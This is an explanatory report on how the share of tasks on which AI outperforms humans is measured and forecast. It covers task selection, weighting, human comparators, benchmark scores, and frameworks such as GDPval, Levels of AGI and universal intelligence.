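# Measuring the share of tasks on which AI exceeds human performance, and forecasting broad superhuman ability

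## What a claim about a share of tasks says

To measure the share of tasks on which artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds human performance, someone picks a set of tasks, has an AI system and some people do them, and calculates the fraction on which the AI did better. Companies and researchers use such numbers to describe AI's progress, and forecasters try to predict when the share will pass some level, such as half or nearly all tasks.

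The comparison is expressed as a fraction because today's AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a profile many researchers call "jagged". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% of them right, against 90.1% for people. Whether AI is better than people therefore depends on the task, and a share summarizes the comparison across many tasks.

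Most readers will have met the idea either as a statement about "most" or "any" tasks or as a test result. OpenAI's Charter, which Goldstuck quotes in *AI is now superior to humans*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) reports Elon Musk's prediction in August 2026 that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. As for test results, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat working professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a benchmark of computer-based work from 44 occupations that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues presented in *GDPval* (2025). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare AI models.

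Only the test result is given as a percentage, but the claims that use "most" and "any" are also about a share. "Most" means more than 50%, and "any" means 100%, so a single digital task on which people stay ahead would make Musk's prediction false. NDTV Profit retold the prediction as "virtually every digital task", which is weaker because it allows exceptions and harder to check because nobody knows how many. The 84.9% is a real measurement, but of something much narrower than economically valuable work. GDPval leaves out manual labor and tasks that depend on communication between people, among others, so the result does not settle whether any model meets the Charter's definition.

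### The formula

The share is the total weight of the tasks on which the AI meets the win condition, divided by the total weight of all the tasks. A task's weight is how much it counts, and the win condition is the rule for deciding when the AI counts as better.

In symbols, number the tasks from 1 to n. Let wᵢ be the weight of task i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the AI meets the win condition on that task and 0 if it does not. Then

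share = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights this is just the number of tasks won divided by the number of tasks.

If an AI beats a person on two one-hour tasks and loses on one eight-hour task, its share of wins is 2/3, or 67%, by count. Weighted by hours, the share is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 8), or 20%. "AI beats people at most of these tasks" is therefore true by count and false by hours. If a judge instead calls the eight-hour task a draw, and ties count as wins, the share is 100% by either measure.

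### The five choices behind the number

Anyone who computes a share has to choose a task set, weights, a human comparator, a win condition and a test setup. Public claims rarely include all five.

The task set is the collection of tasks and the rule used to choose them. For paid work, the usual starting list is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. The 29 benchmarks in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* cover only 924 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, so a share "of the economy" involves a good deal of extrapolation. A different task set can give a very different number. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark from the fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in their November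 2026 paper, about six months after OpenAI's 84.9%, even though models had improved in between. Both numbers can be right because they are shares of different task sets.

A share can weight tasks equally, by the hours people spend on them, or by the wages employers pay for them. Weighting by wages makes an hour of a surgeon's work count for more than an hour of a clerk's.

The human comparator is the person or group whose performance the AI must exceed. The human baseline is the measured performance of that comparator on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) instead tested 12 licensed junior accountants on simplified accounting tasks for Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks.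 They averaged about 37%. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, spread over four tasks. In the formula, that is a share of 100% over four tasks, with junior accountants as the comparator. Senior accountants might have scored higher than 37%, and a random sample of adults would almost certainly have scored lower.

Some claims define the comparator by percentile, or position in a ranked group. A model "at the 90th percentile" on an exam scored higher than 90% of the people who took it. That figure is a share of people, and it doesn't measure how many of the exam's tasks the model did better on than they did.

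The win condition matters even when everyone agrees on the tasks and the people. On GDPval, an expert in the occupation ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard has one figure for wins and another for wins plus ties. The 84.9% counts wins plus ties, so it supports "as good as or better than" but not "better than". It is also a win rate, the fraction of individual comparisons decided in the AI's favor, which can differ from the share of tasks on which the AI wins. If an AI won 60% of the comparisons on every task, its win rate would be 60%, but its share of tasks would be 100% under a rule that awards each task to whoever wins most of the comparisons on it.

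Finally, the share depends on the test setup, meaning the tools, instructions, time and software that testers give the model. The setup matters most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the organizers' standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns to deal with unfamiliar environments. Goldstuck reports that the same model scored 99.9% on the same test with an adapter that preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next. Which score to use depends on whether the claim is about the model as most people would run it or about the best result anyone can get from it.

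### Scores and indexes

An average test score is the number people most easily mistake for a share of tasks. A score of 50% means that the AI earned half the marks, and comparing it with people requires a human baseline. The best model scored about 50% on the clock-reading test, far below the human score, but the same score on Barton's accounting tasks would have been comfortably above the average accountant's.

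Comparing an AI's score with a human baseline helps, but it doesn't give the share of tasks on which the AI is better. Stanford HAI reports the best model's result on each benchmark as a percentage of human performance, so 105% means 5% better than the baseline. Each percentage is still an average across a benchmark's tasks. Suppose people score 70 on each of ten tasks, and an AI scores 100 on five and 50 on the other five. The AI's average is 75, or 107% of the human baseline, but it outperforms people on only half the tasks.

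Saturation also skews averages across benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another, and researchers then turn to harder tests. The benchmarks in use at any moment therefore lean toward work that AI has not yet mastered, and an average over them may well understate how AI would do on ordinary tasks. But test builders also prefer tasks that they can specify completely and grade reliably, which excludes a lot of real work and tends to make the average overstate AI's performance. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

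An index of general ability is even further from a share of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, places all models on a single scale. Epoch estimates the relative difficulty of each benchmark by looking at models that took several of them, and a model rates higher if it does well on the hard ones. This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks have saturated. However, Epoch calls a value on the scale "an abstract number". To make it concrete, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score for a model at a given level. This expected score has the same limits as any other test score.

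Some indexes look more like percentages and are easier to misread. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to OpenAI, that index was a weighted average of ten tests in April 2026. The score does not mean that the model outperforms people on 61% of tasks or tests.

Readers also cannot work out a share from a reported gain alone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a successor to GDPval with longer and more complex work. A gain of that size could take a model from 20% to 26.2% or from 90% to 96.2%.

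### Capability, automation and use

The share of tasks in this report is a claim about capability, measured against a human comparator. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it. This share can be confused with two other percentages about work. One is the share of jobs that AI could automate, meaning that the system would do the tasks in place of a person. The other measures use, which is how much of their work people now give to AI, with or without supervision.

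Estimates of automation often start from "exposure", which is a looser standard than capability. The best-known ratings, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, give an O*NET task a 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic, in a study of AI's effects on the labor market, reports that by this measure 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are within reach of language models. This does not mean that AI is better than people at 94% of those tasks, because the raters judged speed and did not compare AI's finished work with a person's. A programmer who finishes in half the time with AI's help may still be doing the part that the AI cannot.

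An AI can exceed people at many of the tasks in a job without replacing the worker. In Anthropic's example, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so automating the grading does not eliminate the teacher's job. Anthropic also cites a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which effects on employment may appear only once AI has reached every task in a job to some degree. On that view, an AI could exceed people on 80% of the tasks in every occupation and replace hardly anyone. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though it found tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers.

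Actual use is lower still. The exposure ratings give 94%, but Anthropic found that people's work with its model Claude covered 33% of tasks, counting a task at half weight when people used Claude as a helper instead of handing the task over. Anthropic lists legal constraints, missing software and the need for a human to check the result among the causes of such gaps. For example, the ratings mark authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Workers' habits also matter. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that exposure explains only about half of the variation in who uses AI for what.

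Measures of use also depend on weights, as in the three-task example. According to TechInformed, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported that 43% of US workers used AI on the job in early 2026, and used it for 5.2% of all work hours. Someone could quote the first figure to make AI sound pervasive or the second to make it sound marginal. The same survey, by Bick and colleagues, gives a third impression by reporting that at least one in five workers used AI in 40% of job tasks.

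The distinction partly explains a puzzle Barton raises, that benchmark scores have soared while AI seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth. If AI saved a fifth of the time in 5.2% of work hours, it would save about 1% of hours across the economy, however well the models do on tests. Patwardhan and colleagues say they test capability directly because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. How much people use AI is therefore weak evidence of how capable it is. Low use may only reflect slow adoption, and where use is high, workers may sensibly be handing over tasks that AI does somewhat worse than they would but finishes in a minute.

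### Putting a date on a share

A forecast adds a time to the claim, either the year in which the share will pass some level or the probability that it will do so by a given year. When many people answer, reports usually quote the median forecast, which is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five people say 2027, 2028, 2031, 2045 and 2090, the median is 2031, but the average is about 2044 because 2090 is so much later than the rest. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it doesn't show how widely the five people disagree.

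Some forecasting studies survey AI researchers, and others survey superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record on past forecasting questions. Two such groups could expect AI to improve at the same rate and still give different dates, because they have different tasks and human baselines in mind. If one forecaster pictures office tasks and an average worker, and another pictures all paid work and the best specialist alive, their dates could be decades apart.

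## Choosing the tasks and their weights

The formula for the share adds up tasks, but a task has no natural size, so whoever writes the list decides how much work counts as one task. Preparing a company's tax return could be one task or five: collecting the documents, entering the figures, deciding which deductions apply, filling in the forms and checking the arithmetic.

Splitting a task into steps can change the share a lot. Suppose a list has ten equally weighted tasks and an AI beats people on five of them, for a share of 50%. One of the tasks it loses is preparing a tax return, because it gets the deductions wrong. If someone replaces that task with its five steps and the AI beats people on four of them, it now wins nine of 14 equally weighted tasks. The share rises to 64%, even though the AI hasn't changed and still can't produce a correct tax return.

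Weighting by hours doesn't fix this. If each original task takes ten hours and each step takes two, the same split raises the share from 50% to 58%. Splitting all five lost tasks the same way raises the share to 83% by count and 90% by hours.

The right list depends on the claim. A firm that plans to have an accountant handle the deductions and an AI do the rest needs the list of steps, while a client who wants a finished return needs the list of whole tasks. The same work can also be listed at very different levels of detail. According to *Working with AI* (2025), a study of which occupations generative AI could help with, O*NET has about 19,000 job-specific tasks, which it links to about 2,000 detailed work activities, then to 332 intermediate ones, which the study used, and finally to 41 general ones. If a category counted only when an AI beat people on every task in it, the AI could beat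 people on 90% of the 19,000 tasks and still have a share of zero at the level of the 41, because each general activity covers hundreds of tasks and could include some of the other 10%.

### Lists of paid work

O*NET's main advantage is that its compilers were describing jobs rather than testing AI, so they had no reason to favor tasks that models do well or badly. O*NET's *Data Collection Overview* lists workers in each job, occupational experts and employers' job postings among the database's sources, along with some newer methods that use AI. O*NET also scores tasks by importance, and researchers can use these scores as weights. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) reports that more than 95% of the task statements in a recent release have an importance score.

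However, O*NET describes tasks without providing a way to test them. "Prepare adjusting journal entries", for example, comes with no ledger and no correct answer, so someone has to write a concrete version and choose how difficult to make it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. The sample is large, but the results apply only to tasks that a language model can attempt in text.

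Researchers nearly always filter the list, and their filters differ. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) started from 18,796 tasks and kept 2,131. Each had to be a task that people can finish on a computer and do more than once a month, in an occupation that mainly involves computers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve computer use. Two studies of "computer work" could therefore report different shares for the same model even if they agreed on how well it did each task.

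The O*NET database also changes between releases. Until release 29.0, O*NET kept a task on an occupation's list if its relevance rating was at least 10%. The minimum then rose to 25%, which affected 80 occupations with new ratings and another 466 task statements elsewhere, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. A share recalculated after that change would have moved slightly even if neither the work nor the AI had changed.

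Turning the database into a benchmark takes many decisions, as GDPval shows. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals in those occupations then wrote tasks from their own experience and matched them to tasks in O*NET. The published set of 220 tasks has the same number for each occupation, so a plain average gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one.

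Another approach is to collect jobs that clients have already paid for, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects. Payment is good evidence that somebody wanted the work, and the price can be used as the task's weight. But people mostly buy freelance work that they can describe to a stranger and receive as a file, and the work of a manager or a nurse seldom comes in that form. Wang and colleagues classified nine of the index's projects and found that they included work from 21.7% of O*NET's broad fields of work, compared with 47.8% for GDPval.

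Neither kind of list covers unpaid activity. A share computed from O*NET excludes activities such as raising one's own children or learning a language for pleasure, so it cannot support a claim about everything people do.

### Lists of subjects and abilities

A list of academic subjects is the easiest to use because exams already exist, with agreed answers and often human scores for comparison. But such a list reflects what schools teach, and few people answer exam questions for a living. Reused exam questions can also be a poor sample of their subject. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, warns that a model's results on existing arithmetic problems may not predict how it does with larger numbers.

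Psychologists' lists of mental abilities aim at something more basic than school subjects. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human intelligence into broad abilities on the basis of a century of test results. Their version has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

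| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

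The breakdown is more useful than the total of 57% because it shows that GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 44% if memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63% if memory storage were left out. The weights within each ability are just as debatable. For example, the quality of a system's synthesized voice counts for 3%, the same as writing and more than calculus.

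Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat all gaps as interchangeable. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage earns nine points from the pair, as if speed could make up for retaining nothing. Reynolds argues that such a system lacks something essential to general intelligence, whereas one that knows a lot but works slowly does not. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, say that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the full profile of scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists ten faculties of its own, faults earlier efforts for incomplete coverage and weak human comparisons.

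GPT-5's score of 57% measures how much of human ability the model has matched. Even with perfect weights, the score would not be the share of tasks on which GPT-5 beats people, because a model gets full marks in mathematics for reaching the level of a well-educated adult and no more for going far beyond it. The score therefore suits claims about "human-level" AI better than claims about superhuman AI.

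### All computable tasks

People chose the tasks on all of these lists. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) tried to avoid this by including every task that a computer could in principle set.

They describe a task as an environment, which sends the AI observations and rewards and receives its actions. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. An AI's intelligence is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect across all such environments:

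Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the AI, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the AI's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, like wᵢ in the formula for the share. V replaces the win or loss, and there is no human comparator.

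Equal weights are impossible here because the list is infinite. Legg and Hutter instead appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30. This weighting rewards breadth, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others.

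Nobody can calculate K exactly, and the measure has two other serious problems. One is that the score depends almost entirely on very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost all of the score, even though nearly all environments are more complex than that. Running a hospital would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so it would have almost no effect on the score.

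The other problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change which of two AIs ranks higher, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent systems and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that without restricting the machine to simple ones, it can be chosen so that the theoretical agent that is supposed to score highest scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, or so that any given computable strategy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", which means that even the most abstract list of tasks needs somebody to choose the weights.

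Legg and Hutter suggested approximating their measure by testing an AI on randomly generated programs, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test. The measure's main use today is conceptual. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to describe a continuum from human-level AI through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to a theoretical limit, and they stress that they don't mean it literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they offer the option of restricting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". The restriction could be a strict cutoff, which would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about the theoretical limit, or a softer rule that makes tasks of human interest more probable.

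Restricting the measure to tasks that interest people makes it much more relevant to public claims, which are nearly always about things people care about. But someone must again decide what interests people, and the measure was attractive because it avoided that decision. Future interests are even harder to determine, because nobody can sample them now.

### Equal weights, hours, wages or value

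Suppose a home care aide spends 30 hours on one task at $16 an hour, and a lawyer spends 8 hours on another at $90 an hour. An AI does better than the lawyer but worse than the aide. The share of tasks on which it exceeds human performance is 50% with equal weights, 21% weighted by hours, and 60% weighted by total wages, so it exceeds humans on "most" tasks only when they are weighted by wages.

Equal weights are simple and transparent, but they are the most arbitrary choice, because filling in an annual form counts as much as the main activity of the job.

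Weighting tasks by hours fits the ordinary meaning of "most of the work people do". O*NET records how often workers do a task, in seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", but not how long it takes. An annual audit may take a month, while an hourly check may take a minute. *Working with AI* combined these frequencies with O*NET's relevance ratings and employment figures to estimate how often US workers do each activity, and describes the result as rough. Weighting tasks accurately by hours would require asking workers how they spend their time.

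Wages are easier to find. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each GDPval task by multiplying its estimated completion time by the occupation's median hourly wage. But this gives every hour in a job the same value, so an hour of a surgeon's paperwork counts as much as an hour of surgery. Wages also respond to AI. If AI makes translation nearly free, employers will pay human translators less in total, and translation's weight will fall just as AI becomes very good at it. A forecaster tracking a wage-weighted share over several years should therefore fix wages at their level in one year.

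Economic value is broader than wages, since people may value work at far more than they pay for it. No database lists that value for each task, so in practice wages serve as a proxy.

Kan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reject all of these weights for their own purpose. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can get a high return from the best models, rather than from the economy as a whole. They therefore built GDPx around those sectors, and call it a mistake to base a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET.

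This is persuasive advice for an investor, or for someone trying to tell the leading models apart. A model that improves at ordinary office work it already does well may bring in little new money, while one that can design chips might bring in a lot. But tasks chosen this way cannot support a claim about "most tasks". The 11 fields in GDPx are not a sample of anything larger, so neither the best model's low score nor a score of 90% would show whether AI does better than humans at most work.

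### How selection biases the share

Even with the right population and weights, the tasks that end up in a test may be unrepresentative. Suppose a population has 1,000 equally weighted tasks. An AI beats people on 300 of the 400 tasks that are easy to specify and grade. It also wins on 180 of the other 600, which are vaguer, such as settling a dispute between two departments. The AI's true share is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%.

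A researcher who keeps only the tasks that are easy to specify and grade will report 300 out of 400, or 75%. Real benchmarks have a similar bias. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks to O*NET and found that most of the effort goes to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. By their estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they analyzed involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance to convenience.

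This error probably overstates AI's share. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the instructions left out context that a worker would normally have to find. Developers also use benchmarks to guide training, as Wang and colleagues note, so models get more practice at the kind of work in benchmarks. The error would understate the share only if models did better on vague work than on clear work.

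Filtering out tasks that current models solve lowers the measured share. If an AI wins 300 of 400 tasks and the researcher drops those 300, the AI's share of the remaining 100 is zero by design. A better model that wins the same 300 tasks and 20 of the remaining 100 will score 20% on the filtered test, though its true share is 80%. Kan and colleagues say they wanted finance and cybersecurity tasks that the leading models solve less than 20% of the time, so a low score on GDPx is partly a result of how they built it. Choosing hard tasks is reasonable in a test meant to distinguish between strong models, but the score can't be used to estimate the share.

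Retiring saturated tests also understates the share, even if the original tests were a fair sample. Suppose the 400 gradable tasks belong to four tests of 100 tasks each, and the AI wins 100, 100, 80 and 20. Dropping the two saturated tests cuts its measured share from 75% to 50%. If researchers do this every year and add harder tests, the measured share could stay near 50% for a decade while the true share climbs toward 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest avoiding saturation by comparing new models with stronger models instead of with people. That would keep GDPval useful for ranking models, but it would no longer compare them with humans.

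### Drawing a fair sample

*Measuring what Matters* found that 27.0% of the benchmarks it reviewed used convenience sampling, meaning their builders took whatever tasks were at hand. Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each part of the population. Someone who wants the measured share to support a general claim can do better in four steps.

1. Define the population before testing any model. "Tasks in O*NET 30.2 that a person can finish on a computer, weighted by hours" is a definition, and "knowledge work" isn't. The definition should also fix the size of a task, so that nobody can split the lost ones later.

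2. Sample at random. With 400 tasks drawn at random and equal weights, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way at 95% confidence, however large the population. If each task's chance of selection is proportional to its weight, the plain fraction of sampled tasks won is an estimate of the weighted share. Those who cannot sample at random should explain how far their results generalize, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends.

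3. Freeze the sample. The easy tasks stay in after models have mastered them, and the tasks stay private so that developers can't train on them. If they leak, the remedy is a fresh random draw from the same population, not a harder set.

4. Publish the exclusions and their weight. Suppose 30% of the population by weight was impossible to test, and the AI won 80% of the rest. Its share of the whole population is then at least 56%, if it would lose everything that was left out, and at most 86%, if it would win it all.

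## Choosing the humans to compare with

Even with a fair sample of tasks, evaluators still have to choose which humans the AI must outperform. Few adults can prepare a company's tax return, so an AI that prepares a mediocre one does better than the median adult and worse than nearly every accountant. OpenAI's Charter only says "humans", which could mean typical adults or professionals.

The main options suit different questions:

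| Human comparator | Question |
|---|---|
| Median adult | Is the AI better at this than a typical person? |
| Educated adult | Does the AI have the abilities that people normally develop by the end of their schooling? |
| Working professional | Would a customer get better work from the AI than from a typical person in the job? |
| 90th-percentile professional | Is the AI better than nearly everyone an employer could hire? |
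| Best specialist | Is the AI better at this than anyone alive? |
| Committee | Is the AI better than a group that can pool its knowledge and catch mistakes? |
| Human using AI | Does a person still add anything to the AI's work? |

Comparators further down the list don't always set a higher bar. On a task that nearly everyone does well, such as recognizing a friend's voice, the median adult is about as good as the best specialist. A committee of beginners may also do worse than one expert. In practice, Hendrycks and colleagues chose the educated adult, GDPval uses working professionals, and one question for a forecasting panel uses the 90th percentile.

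### How the comparator changes the share

Suppose that people's scores on every task follow a bell curve. The AI's standing on a task is how many standard deviations its score is above or below the human mean. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and about two-thirds of people score within one of the mean.) Suppose also that the AI's standings across tasks follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

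A person at the median stands at 0, one at the 90th percentile at about 1.28, and one at the 99th at about 2.33. The share of tasks on which the AI beats a comparator who stands at z is

share = Φ((m − z) / s)

Here m is the AI's mean standing, s is the spread, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the same AI on the same tasks, the share is Φ(1.5), or 93%, against the median person; Φ(0.22), or 59%, against the 90th percentile; and Φ(−0.83), or 20%, against the 99th.

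The formula also shows what happens when the AI improves or becomes more uneven:

| Mean standing and spread | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, spread 1 | 93% | 59% | 20% |
| 2.5, spread 1 | 99% | 89% | 57% |
| 1.5, spread 2 | 77% | 54% | 34% |

If an AI improves by one standard deviation on every task, the share of tasks on which it beats the median person rises by only six percentage points, but the share on which it beats someone at the 99th percentile rises by 37. Someone who tracks only the comparison with the median could conclude that progress has nearly stopped, even as the AI is overtaking specialists.

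Doubling the spread lowers the share of tasks on which the AI beats the median human, because the AI has more weak spots. It raises the share on which the AI beats the 99th percentile, because the AI also has more outstanding strengths. Real scores often depart from a bell curve at the extremes, so the 99th-percentile figures depend most on the assumption that scores follow one.

### Percentiles of which population

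*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known percentile levels for AI. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system is better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The 2023 assessment classed AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT as an emerging general one.

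The word "skilled" greatly affects how an AI ranks. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues compare AI only with adults who are literate and fluent in the language. If one adult in 100 has a skill, an AI at the median of those who have it is better than about 99.5% of all adults, so it could truthfully be called average among skilled adults or better than nearly all adults.

Morris and colleagues say that a general system must reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, but they don't specify how many. They expect a very high percentage, but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They match many older definitions of AGI to the competent level, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter to the exceptional level. If the bell curves in the worked example describe skilled adults, that AI reaches the competent level on 93% of tasks and the exceptional level on 20%, so it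 has a good case for being a competent AGI but is far from being an exceptional one.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for classifying agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to classifying systems as simply "narrow" or "general". They proposed five levels based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied the tasks are. A share of tasks also avoids this two-way split, because it can take any value from 0 to 100%.

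*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later proposal from Google DeepMind, sets out a plan for testing based on percentiles. It lists ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

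Testers would give people and the AI the same unpublished tasks under matching conditions, including the same examples and response format. For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms. The representative sample leaves out adults without an upper secondary education because real-world tasks often depend on knowledge people learn at school. This sample is a sensible comparison group for memory or attention, but it would be a weak one for tax law, which most of its members have never studied.

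An AI above the human median in all ten faculties would also meet a standard that far fewer than half of people meet. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The actual share is higher because people who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others.

Recruiting a representative sample for every test is expensive. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by using questions that people had already answered in reasoning tests and in school assessments such as PISA and TIMSS. A language model rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Language models also estimated what fraction of the world's population would answer correctly, based on the original group's success rate and a description of that group. The estimates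 had to account for differences in age, language and access to education, and for how much adults forget after leaving school.

Romero and colleagues convert the estimated fraction p into a level of difficulty:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. The level an AI reaches corresponds to how rare that ability is among people, whichever test the question came from.

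Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on an easier problem. They had language models predict a full sample's success rate from that of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the models were off by three to four percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's rate unchanged gave an average error of about seven points.

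On TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in many countries, the models were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own rates correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse overall. The error also grew with cultural distance. Going from schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much bigger step, so the estimates for the world population are rough.

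The study found that people who reach the same level on different scales are not equally rare. Going up one level divided the estimated fraction of people who succeed by about 32 for the volume of material in a question and by about 5 for knowledge, but barely changed it for comprehension. At these rates, about one person in 33,000 would reach level 3 for volume, compared with about one in 130 for knowledge. After correcting for this, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. The Rosetta Stone mapping also relates human levels to AI models, though it is mainly used for projections.

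### The best human on each task

Suppose a lawyer, a doctor and a programmer each score 90 in their own field and 40 in the other two, and an AI scores 80 in all three. The AI beats each of them in two of the three fields, but it doesn't beat the best human in any. "Better than any human" could describe this AI if it means better overall than any one person, but not if it means that no person is better at anything.

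Most comparators are composites of this kind. For example, nobody works in all 44 of GDPval's occupations. Even the median person in the worked example is a composite, because someone who is average overall is above average at some tasks and below average at others. The AI beats the median on 93% of tasks, but it would beat such a person on 86% if their standings on different tasks were unrelated and varied as much as people do on a single task.

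Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which eight teams, made up of about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, attempted 23 very difficult questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the teams' combined score, which counts a question as solved if at least one team solved it. Whether AI had passed the human level therefore depended on whether "human" meant the average team or all the teams combined.

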